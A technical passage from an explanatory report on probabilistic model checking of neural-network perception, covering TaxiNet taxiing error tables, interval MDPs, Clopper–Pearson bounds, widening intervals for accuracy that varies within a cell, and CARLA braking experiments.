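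The study looks at short runs because a separate planning layer sets waypoints along the route, and the TaxiNet system only steers from one waypoint to the next. A small *N* is therefore reasonable for one leg, but not for a whole trip. If each leg took nine decisions and began with the aircraft centred and straight, the chance of a failure somewhere in ten legs would be 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or more than 80%. Even that starting condition is optimistic, because the aircraft is centred and straight after nine decisions in only about a quarter of runs, and the next leg has to begin from wherever it is.

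These figures use separate tables for position and heading, which turned out to be far too pessimistic at one state. A result from Watson and colleagues, who counted position and heading readings in pairs, helps estimate whether this also holds for the whole system. For a model that mixes bright and dark images in the proportions of the test set, they report a failure probability of at most 30.7% over 40 steps. That bound allows for a one-in-ten chance that the aircraft starts in the worst possible state instead of centred and straight. The chain with separate tables gives about 58% over 40 decisions when the aircraft always starts centred and straight.

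Small differences in how the two papers set up their models may explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of two. Using separate tables seems to nearly double the computed risk over that horizon.

The counts by Watson and colleagues also cast doubt on the 0.98%, which assumes that TaxiNet misreads a right heading as left at the same rate everywhere, in 10.7% of images. When the aircraft was centred and pointing right, and the network correctly placed it on the centre-line, it misread the heading as left in 24 of 557 images, or 4%. The chance of turning right twice depends on the entry for an aircraft slightly right of the line, and multiplying two averages gives only a guess at that entry.

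### What the percentages are worth

TaxiNet puts the aircraft in the correct position class in 62% of the test images and in the correct heading class in 70%, so a high failure probability is unsurprising. But the aircraft does better than these accuracies suggest, because different readings often lead to the same action. When the aircraft is slightly left of the line and pointing straight, both readings are correct at most 25% of the time according to the tables, but the controller turns in the correct direction 55% of the time.

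The motion rule is a bigger problem for anyone using the absolute numbers. A single decision can shift the aircraft by one position class and one heading class, and the middle position classes are 3.2 metres wide and the heading classes about 23 degrees. No real aircraft does this between two camera images. *SAVER* (2024), which describes a sampling-based verification toolbox, uses a TaxiNet benchmark in which a small Cessna taxis at 5 metres per second. At that speed, an aircraft takes about three seconds to drift 3.2 metres sideways if it points 12 degrees off the line, and about one second at 35 degrees. The chain puts both angles in the same heading class and counts both drifts as one step.

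So a "decision" has no fixed length in seconds, and a failure probability per decision can't be converted into one per minute or per trip. The chain's simplifications also distort the risk in both directions. A real system would take many images while the aircraft drifts 3.2 metres, and if their errors were unrelated, a single bad reading would do much less harm than it does in the chain. But the chain lets the controller straighten the aircraft by a whole heading class at once, whereas a heavy aircraft responds slowly to its steering. We can't tell from the model which effect is larger.

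Making the position classes narrower would not solve this by itself. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried grids of up to 101 position classes with the same rule of one class per move. On the finest grid, each class is 16 centimetres wide, so the aircraft needs about fifty moves to get from the centre-line to the edge, compared with three on the five-class grid. The finer model therefore describes a much slower aircraft. Refining the grid properly would require working out the new motion from the aircraft's speed, its steering and the time between images.

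*SAVER* keeps position and heading as continuous numbers. Its controller sets the steering angle to −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*, where *p* is the distance from the line and *θ* is the heading error. The table of nine actions in the 2023 model is a crude version of this rule, which also adds a position error to a heading error and steers against the sum. In the *SAVER* test, the aircraft starts 5 metres off the line, at an angle of 10 degrees, and taxis for 100 metres while noise corrupts the images. It was required to end within 1 metre of the line with at least 90% probability, and it did not meet this requirement. The five-class chain could not express the requirement, because it represents an aircraft on the line and one 1.5 metres away the same way.

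*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), an older simulation study, allows a rough comparison. It reports over 4,000 simulated runs with TaxiNet at random times of day and in random weather, with the aircraft starting up to 8 metres from the centre-line and up to 30 degrees off course. The aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of the runs and met the tracking requirement being tested in only 55.2%. The chain looks worse, with a 21% chance of leaving the taxiway in 29 decisions from a perfect start. This is weak evidence that the chain is too pessimistic, because without a conversion from decisions to seconds we can't tell whether the two cover similar lengths of time.

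Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to check their models against simulations, and they recommend reading the result as an "average-case" analysis. Watson and colleagues advise taking such probabilities "with a grain of salt". Comparisons between networks are more reliable than the probabilities themselves, because the same motion rule applies whichever error table is used. A network that halves the computed risk has probably improved in a way that matters to the controller, unless the comparison depends on how quickly a mistake can be corrected, which the motion rule gets wrong.

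### What the calculation costs

The PRISM query about leaving the taxiway takes less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary laptop at *N* = 30. That time is for the larger of the study's two models, which adds a check on each image. Păsăreanu and colleagues report similar times for their other queries. By comparison, the image-based verification of the braking car took weeks of computing.

The computation needed for model checking depends on the number of true states and the number of possible readings. At the decision step the model stores both, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 combinations for the taxiing aircraft. Running the network on 11,108 images is the only part of the work that gets slower when the network grows, and an engineer does it once, before the model checking starts.

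The number of combinations grows with the square of the number of classes when the readings use the same classes as the states. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the growth for the controller and the motion together, while leaving the readings completely open:

| Position classes | Model states | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 261 | 0.13 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 0.40 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 82 s |

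The times are for a different calculation, which derives what the network must get right for the aircraft to stay safe, but the sizes also apply here. On the finest grid, 91,809 of the 92,709 states each pair one of 303 true states with one of 303 readings.

A model checker can easily handle that many states, but for a system of this size, the labelled images limit the model's detail much sooner. Spread over 303 states, Boeing's test set would have 37 images per state, and a joint error table would have eight times as many entries as there are images.

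A longer horizon also increases computation time, because a model with a step counter contains a copy of every state for each value of the counter. Watson and colleagues used PRISM to compute the failure probability from each of the 15 starting states, which took 7 seconds for a horizon of 40 steps and 482 seconds for one of 1,280.

They avoid most of this by analyzing a 20-step block once. This gives a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other over the block, and a list of the probabilities of failing along the way from each starting state. Combining two consecutive blocks then takes one matrix multiplication, whatever their length. Preparing the blocks for TaxiNet took 80 seconds in total. Most of that was probably overhead, since the method runs 240 separate PRISM queries per block, and a 15-state chain is small enough to multiply out in a spreadsheet.

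Model checking becomes difficult when a system has several parts that each have their own state. Two taxiing aircraft have 15² = 225 joint states, five have about 760,000, and eight have more than 2.5 billion, before counting any readings. Adding speed, wind or a second sensor to a single aircraft also multiplies the number of states.

*Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) raises this limit for chains with a fixed number of steps. PRISM and Storm usually save memory by leaving out zero transition probabilities or merging repeated patterns, but the resulting formats are poorly suited to graphics processors. The paper's tool, Tessa, stores the current probability of every joint state in one large array, with a dimension for each variable. It turns the model's commands into operations on the whole array, without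 writing out the full transition matrix. Software made for training neural networks then runs these operations on a graphics processor.

Li and colleagues tested Tessa on three standard problems: task queues, factories on strike, and a protocol for choosing a leader among processors in a ring. On the largest version of each that any rival tool could solve, Tessa was more than 100 times faster than the next best tool. Part of the speedup comes from running Tessa on a graphics processor, while the rivals ran on an ordinary processor. Tessa's running time still grows exponentially with the number of components, and the array has to fit into the graphics processor's memory.

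Tessa would not help with a single taxiing aircraft, because the calculation already takes a fraction of a second. It could help with several aircraft or many more state variables, but Li and colleagues did not test it on a perception model, and the speed-up there is hard to predict. Tessa works best when each state can lead to many others. A taxiing aircraft has only three possible next states, and Li and colleagues say that the older tools generally need less memory for such sparse models.

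Tessa's array programs can also compute how much a result changes when any one of the model's probabilities changes slightly, which may be more useful here. Li and colleagues use this to find the coin biases that make a simulated die fair. The same calculation on an error table would rank TaxiNet's misreadings by their effect on the failure probability, so an engineer would know which ones to reduce first through training.

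## Allowing for limited data with probability intervals

The error tables come from a finite set of images, and another set of the same size would give slightly different numbers. The calculations so far have treated every estimate as exact, which can make an unsafe system look safe.

For example, suppose that in the three-state chain from the first section, the network misreads 20% of the images taken at the side. The aircraft then has a 5.6% chance of leaving the taxiway within four steps, but the rules allow only 5%. An engineer who doesn't know the 20% tests the network on 100 such images. There is a 27% chance that it misreads 17 or fewer, in which case the computed probability comes out below 5% and the system passes.

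Cleaveland and colleagues checked the effect against 500 simulated trials in which a car approached an obstacle at 20 metres per second from 50 metres away. The car crashed in 330 of them. Because the model's cells do not determine the car's exact motion, the model gives a range of safety probabilities. When it was built from point estimates, this range never contained the observed rate, whatever the cell width. Replacing the estimates with intervals fixed this for narrow cells, but wide cells also needed an allowance for variation inside each cell.

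### A range for one entry

Cleaveland and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, as do Peper and colleagues. Suppose *k* out of *n* images from some state gave a certain reading, and choose an error level α, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. The lower limit is the true rate at which *k* or more such readings would turn up with a probability of only α/2. The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would turn up with a probability of only α/2. In formulas,

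- lower limit = B(α/2; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1)
- upper limit = B(1 − α/2; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

where B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the *q*-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the value below which a share *q* of the distribution lies. Most spreadsheets can compute it. If *k* = 0 the lower limit is 0, and if *k* = *n* the upper limit is 1.

A 95% interval contains the true rate for at least 95% of possible test sets, whatever that rate is. Simpler formulas based on the bell curve can give intervals that contain the true rate less often than claimed, especially when *k* is small. In the toy example, an engineer who used the upper limit instead of the estimate would pass the unsafe system at most 2.5% of the time.

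Here are four entries from the TaxiNet tables. The last column becomes relevant below.

| True state and reading | Count | Estimate | 95% interval | 99.85% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight, read as straight | 4,748 of 7,035 | 67.5% | 66.4–68.6% | 65.7–69.3% |
| far left, read as far left | 101 of 398 | 25% | 21–30% | 19–33% |
| far left, read as centred | 152 of 398 | 38% | 33–43% | 31–46% |
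| pointing left, read as pointing right | 0 of 2,101 | 0 | 0–0.18% | 0–0.34% |

The far-left intervals are at least four times as wide as the one for straight headings, so the estimates are least precise for the states from which the aircraft is most likely to leave the taxiway. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, measuring the far-left row as precisely as the straight-heading row would take around 6,000 far-left images instead of 398.

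The formula also assumes that the images are independent. If the 398 far-left images came from a few passes along the same taxiway and carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the 95% interval for "far left, read as far left" would be about 13–41%.

### Covering the whole table

A failure probability depends on many table entries at once. Separate tables for position and heading have 34 entries in total, so if each entry had its own 95% interval, one or two intervals would typically miss the true value.

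The usual remedy is to use the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances. To be 95% confident in all 34 intervals together, an engineer gives each an error level of 0.05/34, or about 0.0015, which is a confidence level of about 99.85%. The bound holds however the errors of different entries are related.

The 99.85% intervals are only about 1.6 times as wide as the 95% ones. For a joint table with 225 entries, the factor is about 1.9.

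The number that α is divided by determines how much of the table the stated confidence covers. Cleaveland and colleagues use a detector that outputs only yes or no, so each cell has a single unknown probability and they divide α by the number of cells. The algorithm printed in Peper and colleagues' paper instead divides α by the number of possible readings. Their example, a car that must build up speed to climb out of a valley, has 11 possible readings and more than a thousand cells. Dividing by 11 covers any one row of the table at the stated confidence, but covering all the rows together would require dividing by the number of cells as well.

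The intervals are also valid only if the number of images is fixed in advance. An engineer might test 100 images, find the intervals too wide, add 100 more and look again. Each look adds another chance that an interval misses the true value, and stopping when the result looks good raises that chance further. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most of the earlier methods they reviewed and say that it invalidates those methods' correctness proofs.

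One solution is to plan the number of looks at the data and divide α among them too. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Confidence sequences are most useful when a simulator can produce images on demand, and they make no difference for a fixed test set like Boeing's.

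### Finding the worst case inside the intervals

Replacing the probabilities with intervals turns the Markov chain into an interval MDP, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. The probabilities of the transitions out of a state can take any values within their limits that add up to 1. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) describe the analysis as a game against an opponent called nature, who picks the probabilities. The taxiing controller is fixed, so only nature makes choices in that model.

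In PRISM, an engineer writes the intervals where the probabilities used to be:

`if heading = right: [0.480,0.552] → read right, [0.343,0.413] → read straight, [0.086,0.131] → read left`

The query changes from P=? to Pmax=? for the highest failure probability that the intervals allow, or Pmin=? for the lowest.

The checker works backwards from the end of the run, as in the hand calculation for the toy chain. At each state it already knows how risky every successor is, and it needs the allowed distribution that makes the average risk as high as possible. Suilen and colleagues give a simple procedure for this:

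1. Sort the successors from riskiest to safest.
2. Give every successor its lower limit. Whatever is missing from 1 is the budget.
3. Raise the riskiest successor to its upper limit, then the next riskiest, and so on until the budget runs out.

When an aircraft is slightly right of the centre-line and pointing right, but the network has just placed it on the line, the network's heading reading decides the action. If it reads "left", the aircraft turns right and has then turned too far. If it reads "straight", the aircraft continues straight and ends up on the far right, where it has a 20% chance of failing at the next decision. If it reads "right", the aircraft turns left and can't fail at the next decision.

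The lower limits add up to 0.909, which leaves a budget of 0.091.

| Heading reading | Risk that follows | Limits | Estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0.086–0.131 | 0.107 | 0.131 |
| straight | 0.20 | 0.343–0.413 | 0.377 | 0.389 |
| right | 0 | 0.480–0.552 | 0.516 | 0.480 |

Raising "left" to its upper limit uses 0.045 of the budget. The remaining 0.046 goes to "straight", which stays below its upper limit. The risk over these two decisions is then 0.131 + 0.389 × 0.20 = 0.209, compared with 0.182 from the estimates. In a full calculation, the 0.20 would be a worst-case value from the step before.

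The same procedure gives a range for the simplest result of the previous section, the 0.98% chance that an aircraft starting centred and straight turns too far within two decisions. With all intervals at 99.85%, and leaving out errors that never occurred in the data, the range is about 0.7% to 1.5%. So even for the shortest possible failure, 11,108 images determine the probability only to within a factor of about two.

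### An interval for the result itself

Păsăreanu and colleagues took another approach. They used FACT, a tool introduced by Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016), to compute a confidence interval for the failure probability directly. Its inputs are a Markov chain with a symbol for each unknown probability, the property to check, a confidence level and the observed counts.

FACT first derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown symbols. It then uses the counts to compute an interval for each symbol, and searches within those intervals for the values that minimize and maximize the formula.

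An interval MDP also gives a range for the failure probability, but it treats repeated use of the same entry differently. As *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) explains, a symbol has one value throughout the model, whereas an interval can take a different value at each state.

For example, TaxiNet reads 30% of straight headings as "left". This error is harmful when the aircraft is centred, because it causes a needless right turn. It is helpful when the aircraft is slightly left of the line but the network places it on the line, because a right turn is then correct. An interval MDP allows an error rate of 32% in the harmful case and 29% in the helpful one. FACT has to use the same rate for both, so its range can be narrower.

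Using one formula for the whole run takes more computing time than using an interval MDP. The formula grows quickly with the number of steps and is hard to optimise, whereas an interval MDP needs only some sorting and adding at each state. In the TaxiNet study, FACT could not go beyond *N* = 4 (three decisions) within the two-hour limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a newer version of the method that should scale better, but found it wasn't yet mature enough for their models.

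They also had trouble with very small probabilities. For an event with a probability of about one in a million, the computed intervals should have widened steadily as the requested confidence increased, but did not. They suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers. This is awkward because a system fit for use should have a very small failure probability.

### Errors that never appeared in the data

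Nine of the 34 TaxiNet entries have a count of zero. For such entries, the upper Clopper–Pearson limit simplifies to 1 − (α/2)^(1/*n*). With zero errors in 2,101 images, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 0.18% at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below one in 10,000, TaxiNet would have to classify about 36,900 images of left headings without once outputting "right".

Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an interval analysis should include these unobserved errors, each with its own symbol and a count of zero. But in one reported test, the extra symbols increased FACT's running time from 6 seconds to 141. With them, FACT gave a result for only one property, the chance of turning too far, and only up to *N* = 3. They therefore left the unobserved errors out of their main results, which they justify by noting that the interval for that one property was nearly the same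 with and without them.

The difference was so small because TaxiNet's common errors already account for nearly all of the risk of turning too far within two decisions. Adding the nine entries to the interval MDP raises the upper end of the range for that risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Unobserved errors could matter more in some other states. According to the tables, an aircraft at the far left of the taxiway, pointing straight, has a 0.8% chance of turning left and leaving the taxiway at the next decision. None of the 398 far-left images was read as "right of the line", but the true rate could still be 0.9%, which would raise the chance of leaving the taxiway to 1.4%.

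Unobserved errors also matter more as the network improves. If TaxiNet made its common errors a hundred times less often, unobserved errors could be the largest part of the upper bound. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest trying to prove, by analysing the network, that certain errors cannot happen. A proof would justify removing the entries for those errors from the model.

Zero counts also cause a technical problem. Their intervals have a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit above 0, which the definitions used by Suilen and colleagues and by Cleaveland and colleagues don't allow. Under both definitions, a transition either is impossible, with both limits at 0, or has a lower limit above 0.

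The reason is how checkers handle runs with no time limit. A checker first finds the states where an error is impossible or certain by looking only at which transitions exist. Suppose an aircraft can leave some state only through an error, which has probability *p* at each step. The error never happens if *p* is 0, but is certain to happen eventually if *p* is even slightly above 0. An interval for *p* that includes 0 covers both cases, so the checker can't classify the state from the transitions alone.

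This jump disappears when the number of steps *n* is fixed, because the failure probability, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, then falls smoothly to 0 as *p* does. The sorting procedure also works with lower limits of 0, so for a single leg of a taxi route, the restriction comes only from what the software accepts.

Two quick fixes satisfy such software. Setting both limits to 0 is optimistic, because it removes the error from the model. Raising the lower limit to a tiny positive number keeps the error in. This is harmless if the misreading leads somewhere risky, because the worst case then uses the upper limit anyway. But if the misreading leads somewhere safer than the alternatives, the model gives the aircraft a guaranteed chance of escape at every step, and without a time limit, even a tiny chance per step can make eventual escape certain.

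In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show how verification changes when intervals include 0. They call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above 0. For stable models, the first stage is the same as for an ordinary MDP, and their program handled models with up to 14.9 million transitions. In an unstable model, nature can set the probability of some transitions to 0, so verification becomes a game between the controller and nature. They show how to construct this game, but it can be exponentially larger than the original model, and they implemented algorithms only for stable models.

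They also argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, since every observed transition has a positive probability. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) relies on the same fact. However, this makes a learned model stable only because the model leaves out transitions that were not observed.

Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite sample can rule out a transition of arbitrarily small probability, so a guarantee for runs without a time limit needs an assumption as well as data. The engineer can declare in advance which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If every possible misreading occurred in at least one image in 1,000, for instance, 3,000 images without a particular misreading would rule it out with 95% confidence. It is hard to see what would justify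 such a minimum for a camera and a neural network.

### Two probabilities in one claim

The final result contains two probabilities, which Peper and colleagues write one inside the other:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is about the aircraft, and setting β = 0.015 means that at most 1.5% of runs fail. Because the engineer has only one test set, the outer probability covers the others that might have been collected. With α = 0.05, at least 95% of them give a correct bound. The 5% is not the chance that the aircraft fails, and it doesn't indicate how high the true failure rate is when the bound is wrong.

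An engineer can choose α freely, but higher confidence widens the intervals and raises β. In the two-decision example, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the upper bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Lowering β substantially requires more images or a better network.

The outer probability accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. It assumes that the table has the right structure and that the images come from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Peper and colleagues check the second assumption separately on new data. The first assumption fails for the separate heading table. That table's 99.85% interval for reading a straight heading as "left" is 29% to 32%, but the paired counts gave 76% for cases where the aircraft was slightly left of the line and the network had placed it on the line. The interval is narrow because it averages over thousands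 of images from different positions, and collecting more images would only narrow it around the same wrong number.

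## When accuracy varies inside a cell

A confidence interval for a cell accounts for the uncertainty from having few images, but it describes only the average error rate over the cell. The vehicle is at one point in the cell when the camera takes an image, and the network may do much worse there than on average.

Cleaveland and colleagues study this with a synthetic obstacle detector, whose detection probability they chose themselves. At a distance of *x* metres from the obstacle it is

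*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.1 · (*x* − 35))).

This detector finds the obstacle in 62% of images at 30 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so its detection rate varies by 24 percentage points within a single cell from 30 to 40 metres. If the images are spread evenly across the cell, the average rate is 50%. With 50 detections in 100 images, the 95% interval is 40–60%, and with 500 in 1,000 it is 47–53%. Neither interval contains the 38% rate at 40 metres, and adding more images moves the interval further from 38% because it narrows around the average.

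The difference compounds over several images. If misses are independent, a car that takes three images close to 40 metres has a 24% chance of missing the obstacle in all three. Using the cell's average miss rate gives 12.5%.

Verifiers already allow for the unknown position inside a cell when they model motion. For their car in a valley, Peper and colleagues work out where the car could go from each corner of a cell and include every cell in between. But they use one interval per reading for the whole cell, without allowing for variation inside it. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that cells can make the error model inaccurate, but avoid the problem by assuming that the probabilities of the readings depend only on the cell and the environment condition, such as bright or dim light.

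That assumption is hard to believe for the taxiing aircraft. The "slightly left" class runs from 1.6 to 4.8 metres left of the line, and TaxiNet's average position error is 1.2 metres. If the errors followed an unbiased bell curve with that average size, the network would place the aircraft on the centre-line in 48% of images at the near edge of the class and in 2% at the far edge. The real errors are biased, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but a single probability for the whole class can't be right at both edges.

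### Widening the intervals

The method of Cleaveland and colleagues has three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into cells, either of equal width or with equal numbers of images. These cells don't have to match the ones in the motion model.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each cell, dividing the permitted error level by the number of cells.
3. Fit one logistic curve to all the images. In each cell, subtract the curve's lowest value from its highest to get the spread δ, then lower the bottom of the interval by δ and raise the top by δ.

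Suppose the cell from 30 to 40 metres has an interval of 41–59% after step 2. The fitted curve changes by about 24 points across the cell, so step 3 widens the interval to 16–84%.

This works because the average lies between the lowest and highest rates in the cell, so no rate differs from the average by more than the spread. If the interval from step 2 contains the average, and δ is at least as large as the true spread, the widened interval contains every rate in the cell.

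The full spread is needed only if the images come almost entirely from one end of the cell. When they come evenly from the whole cell and the curve is nearly straight, the average is in the middle and half the spread is enough. That fits an experiment in which Cleaveland and colleagues applied only 70% of the widening. The resulting range of safety probabilities still contained the rate they measured with the synthetic detector.

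Far from the obstacle, where detections are rare, widening the interval can push its lower limit below 0, so the engineer has to set it to 0. A lower limit of 0 causes problems in models without a time limit, but not here, because every run ends in a stop or a collision within a bounded number of steps.

### Choosing the width

Narrow cells need little widening but contain few images. The calculation below shows this trade-off for the synthetic detector, with 1,000 images spaced evenly over a 50-metre approach. Each row describes a cell centred on 35 metres, in which the detector finds the obstacle in exactly half the images. The confidence level is 95% for all the cells together.

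| Cell width | Images | True rates in the cell | Interval from the data | Widening each way | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 20 | 49–51% | 16–84% | 2.5 points | 14–86% |
| 2 m | 40 | 48–52% | 26–74% | 5.0 points | 21–79% |
| 5 m | 100 | 44–56% | 36–64% | 12.4 points | 23–77% |
| 10 m | 200 | 38–62% | 41–59% | 24.5 points | 16–84% |
| 25 m | 500 | 22–78% | 45–55% | 55.5 points | 0–100% |

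The best width here is about 5 metres. With ten times as many images it would be about 2 metres, and the widened interval would shrink to 37–63%.

Without widening, the intervals contain all the true rates in cells up to 5 metres wide, but only because there are so few images. With 1,000 images in the 5-metre cell, the unwidened interval would be about 45.5–54.5%, which would not contain the true range. So an engineer who skips the widening can make a safe model unsafe by collecting more data.

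Widening the interval makes the estimated risk more pessimistic, and the effect compounds from one image to the next. In the 5-metre cell, the detector actually misses the obstacle in at most 56% of images, so the chance of five misses in a row is under 6%. The widened interval allows a miss rate of up to 77%, which raises the upper bound on that chance to 27%.

### The theorem and its premise

A model is conservative if the lower bound on safety that it gives is never above the real system's probability of safety. Cleaveland and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result. Let *P*min and *P*max be the lowest and highest safety probabilities that the whole model allows. Then, with a confidence level that the engineer chooses,

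*P*min ≤ Pr(the real system is safe) ≤ *P*max.

The motion model must include every cell the car could reach from any point in its current cell. The proof also assumes that the images are independent and that, in every cell, the fitted curve's spread is at least as large as the true spread.

Cleaveland and colleagues do not prove this premise. They explain in a footnote that, in practice, it means the curve would match the true detection rates with suitable parameters. They say it "largely" held in their tests and leave the theory to future work.

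A fitted curve can violate the premise even if it belongs to the right family, because it is estimated from a finite number of images. If the true slope is 0.1 per metre and the fitted slope is 0.095, the fitted curve gives a spread in accuracy of 23.3 percentage points between 30 and 40 metres, instead of 24.5. An error this small rarely matters, because the method usually widens by more than necessary.

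A fitted curve with the wrong shape is more dangerous. A logistic curve in distance can only fall as distance grows, so it can't represent a local dip. Suppose a detector finds an obstacle in 90% of images between 20 and 25 metres, except for a one-metre stretch where a shadow cuts the rate to 30%. The average over the cell is 78%. If there are plenty of images and the fitted curve changes by five points across the cell, the widened lower limit stays above 70%, even though the true minimum is 30%.

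No statistical method can remove the need for some premise of this kind. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at each value of a continuous variable. Barber proved that if the intervals must be valid whatever the relationship between the variable and the probability, their average width stays above a fixed limit, however much data there is. For example, if the true probability is 50% everywhere, 95% intervals must have an average width of at least 95 percentage points.

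A continuous distance almost never repeats exactly, so the data can't show the detection rate at any single distance. If half the images contain a detection, the detector could have a 50% chance at every distance, or it could always succeed at some exact distances and always fail at others, in a pattern too fine to see. Only an assumption about how quickly the rate can change with distance rules out the second possibility.

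*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that narrow intervals are possible when the variable takes far fewer values than the square of the sample size. Dividing the distances into cells meets this condition, but the intervals then cover only the average accuracy in each cell, and accuracy at a particular distance may differ from that average.

An engineer could replace the fitted curve with an explicit limit on how much the rate can change per metre. The synthetic detector's rate never changes by more than 2.5 points per metre. An engineer who could defend a limit of 3 points would widen the interval for a 5-metre cell by 15 points and would not need to assume a particular curve shape. The limit has to come from knowledge of the detector, though. Barber, reviewing earlier work, notes that an interval for the rate at a given point can't both stay valid for rough curves and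 become narrow whenever the curve is smooth.

### Two braking tests

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on the braking car from the previous section, which starts 50 metres from a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. It must stay more than 5 metres away. Its controller uses two quantities:

- time to collision = distance / speed
- warning index = (distance − braking distance) / (speed × 2 seconds)

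The two seconds stand for a human driver's reaction time. When the detector reports the obstacle, the car brakes fully if each quantity has fallen to its threshold, lightly if only one has, and not at all otherwise. If the detector misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake in that step.

The car's starting conditions leave little room for missed detections. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, for example, it needs 25 metres to stop. It must then brake fully from 30 metres onwards, where the synthetic detector still misses the obstacle in 38% of images.

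For the second test, Cleaveland and colleagues used a version of YOLO11, a widely available image-recognition network, in the driving simulator CARLA. The obstacle was a red Toyota Prius. They collected 181,000 labelled perception readings from 500 runs at a constant 6 metres per second, starting about 210 metres from the Prius. In another 500 CARLA runs, with the braking controller, the car crashed 330 times. This gives a 95% interval of 62–70% for the crash rate and 30–38% for the probability of safety.

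The paper compares four ways of estimating the detection rates in each cell. The table lists the cell widths at which the model's range of safety probabilities contained the measured probability.

| Detection rates in the model | Synthetic detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| point estimates | similar to unwidened intervals, but with narrower ranges | none |
| intervals without widening | very narrow cells only | narrow cells only |
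| confidence interval of the logistic curve itself | almost the same as with the true rates | failed in narrow cells |
| intervals with widening | all widths tested | all widths tested |

The synthetic test favours any method that uses a logistic curve, because the true rates lie exactly on one. In the more informative CARLA test, the curve's own confidence interval failed in narrow cells, probably because YOLO11's detection rate doesn't follow a logistic curve. The interval allows for uncertainty about the curve's parameters, but not for a wrong shape. In wide cells, the curve changes enough from one end to the other to mask the error.

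This result also conflicts with the footnote, since no choice of parameters would make the curve match the true rates. The widened intervals could still work because they use the curve only for the spread and the data for the average.

The fact that a range contains the measured rate means little by itself, since a range of 0–100% always would. Cleaveland and colleagues call their ranges "quite conservative" for wide cells. They also tested only one starting condition, from which the car crashes two times in three. A system fit for use would fail far less often, and the widened miss rates could then compound to make the computed bound many times higher than the true risk.

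### Slow data for a fast car

The perception data come from a car moving at 6 metres per second, but the braking car starts at 20. If the detector does worse at higher speed, the model's detection rates are too high. Widening doesn't correct for this, because the curve depends only on distance and none of the images were taken at 20 metres per second.

Motion blur is a plausible cause of varying accuracy inside a cell. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) reports that detection failures increase with the severity of the blur. CARLA's simulated camera has a default blur strength of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to its *Sensors reference*. Cleaveland and colleagues do not state their camera settings.

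For an obstacle straight ahead, however, the blur should be tiny. *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication* (2025) gives a formula for blur in terms of speed, exposure time, distance and viewing angle. CARLA's default camera settings are an exposure of 1/60 second, a 90-degree field of view and images 800 pixels wide. In a real camera with these settings, the outer edge of a parked car 30 metres ahead would move by about 0.13 pixels during the exposure at 20 metres per second, and by 0.04 pixels at 6 metres per second. If the camera pointed sideways, an object at the same distance would move by more than 4 pixels at the higher speed. Blur is therefore a much bigger concern for a vehicle that turns, or that watches for pedestrians beside the road, than for this test.

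Braking itself may matter more. A braking car tips forward, which shifts the obstacle in the image, and the constant-speed runs contain no such images.

Point estimates never gave a range that contained the measured safety rate, even in narrow cells, which hints at a difference between the slow and fast runs. This happened even though the CARLA data contain about 860 images per metre, which should keep the standard error of a point estimate for a one-metre cell below two percentage points. A change in the detector's behaviour could explain the result, but so could dependence between successive images in the braking runs. The ranges may also have been too narrow to contain an interval eight points wide.

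The method can include speed, since its cells and curve can have more than one dimension. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) describes such a curve for detectors on a car-mounted camera, using each object's apparent speed, its size in the image and the brightness of the scene as inputs. The data for such a curve are likely to be uneven. Only 6.8% of the objects in that study moved faster than 20 pixels per frame, although the test set had more than 50,000 objects. Ten speed bands would also mean ten times as many cells, and collecting enough fast approaches for each would take many more runs.

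### Many images from few runs

The 181,000 readings come from only 500 runs, or 362 per run. The car took an image about every 0.6 metres, so each run produced eight or nine images in every 5-metre cell. These images are far from independent, like successive images from one nuScenes scene.

For such a cell, with 4,300 images and a detection rate near 50%, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an interval of about ±2.5 points when the overall confidence across 42 cells is 95%. If the images from each run carried no more information than a single image, the cell would have only 500 independent results and the interval should be about ±7 points. Widening may have made up for the difference in the CARLA test, but the theorem doesn't account for it.

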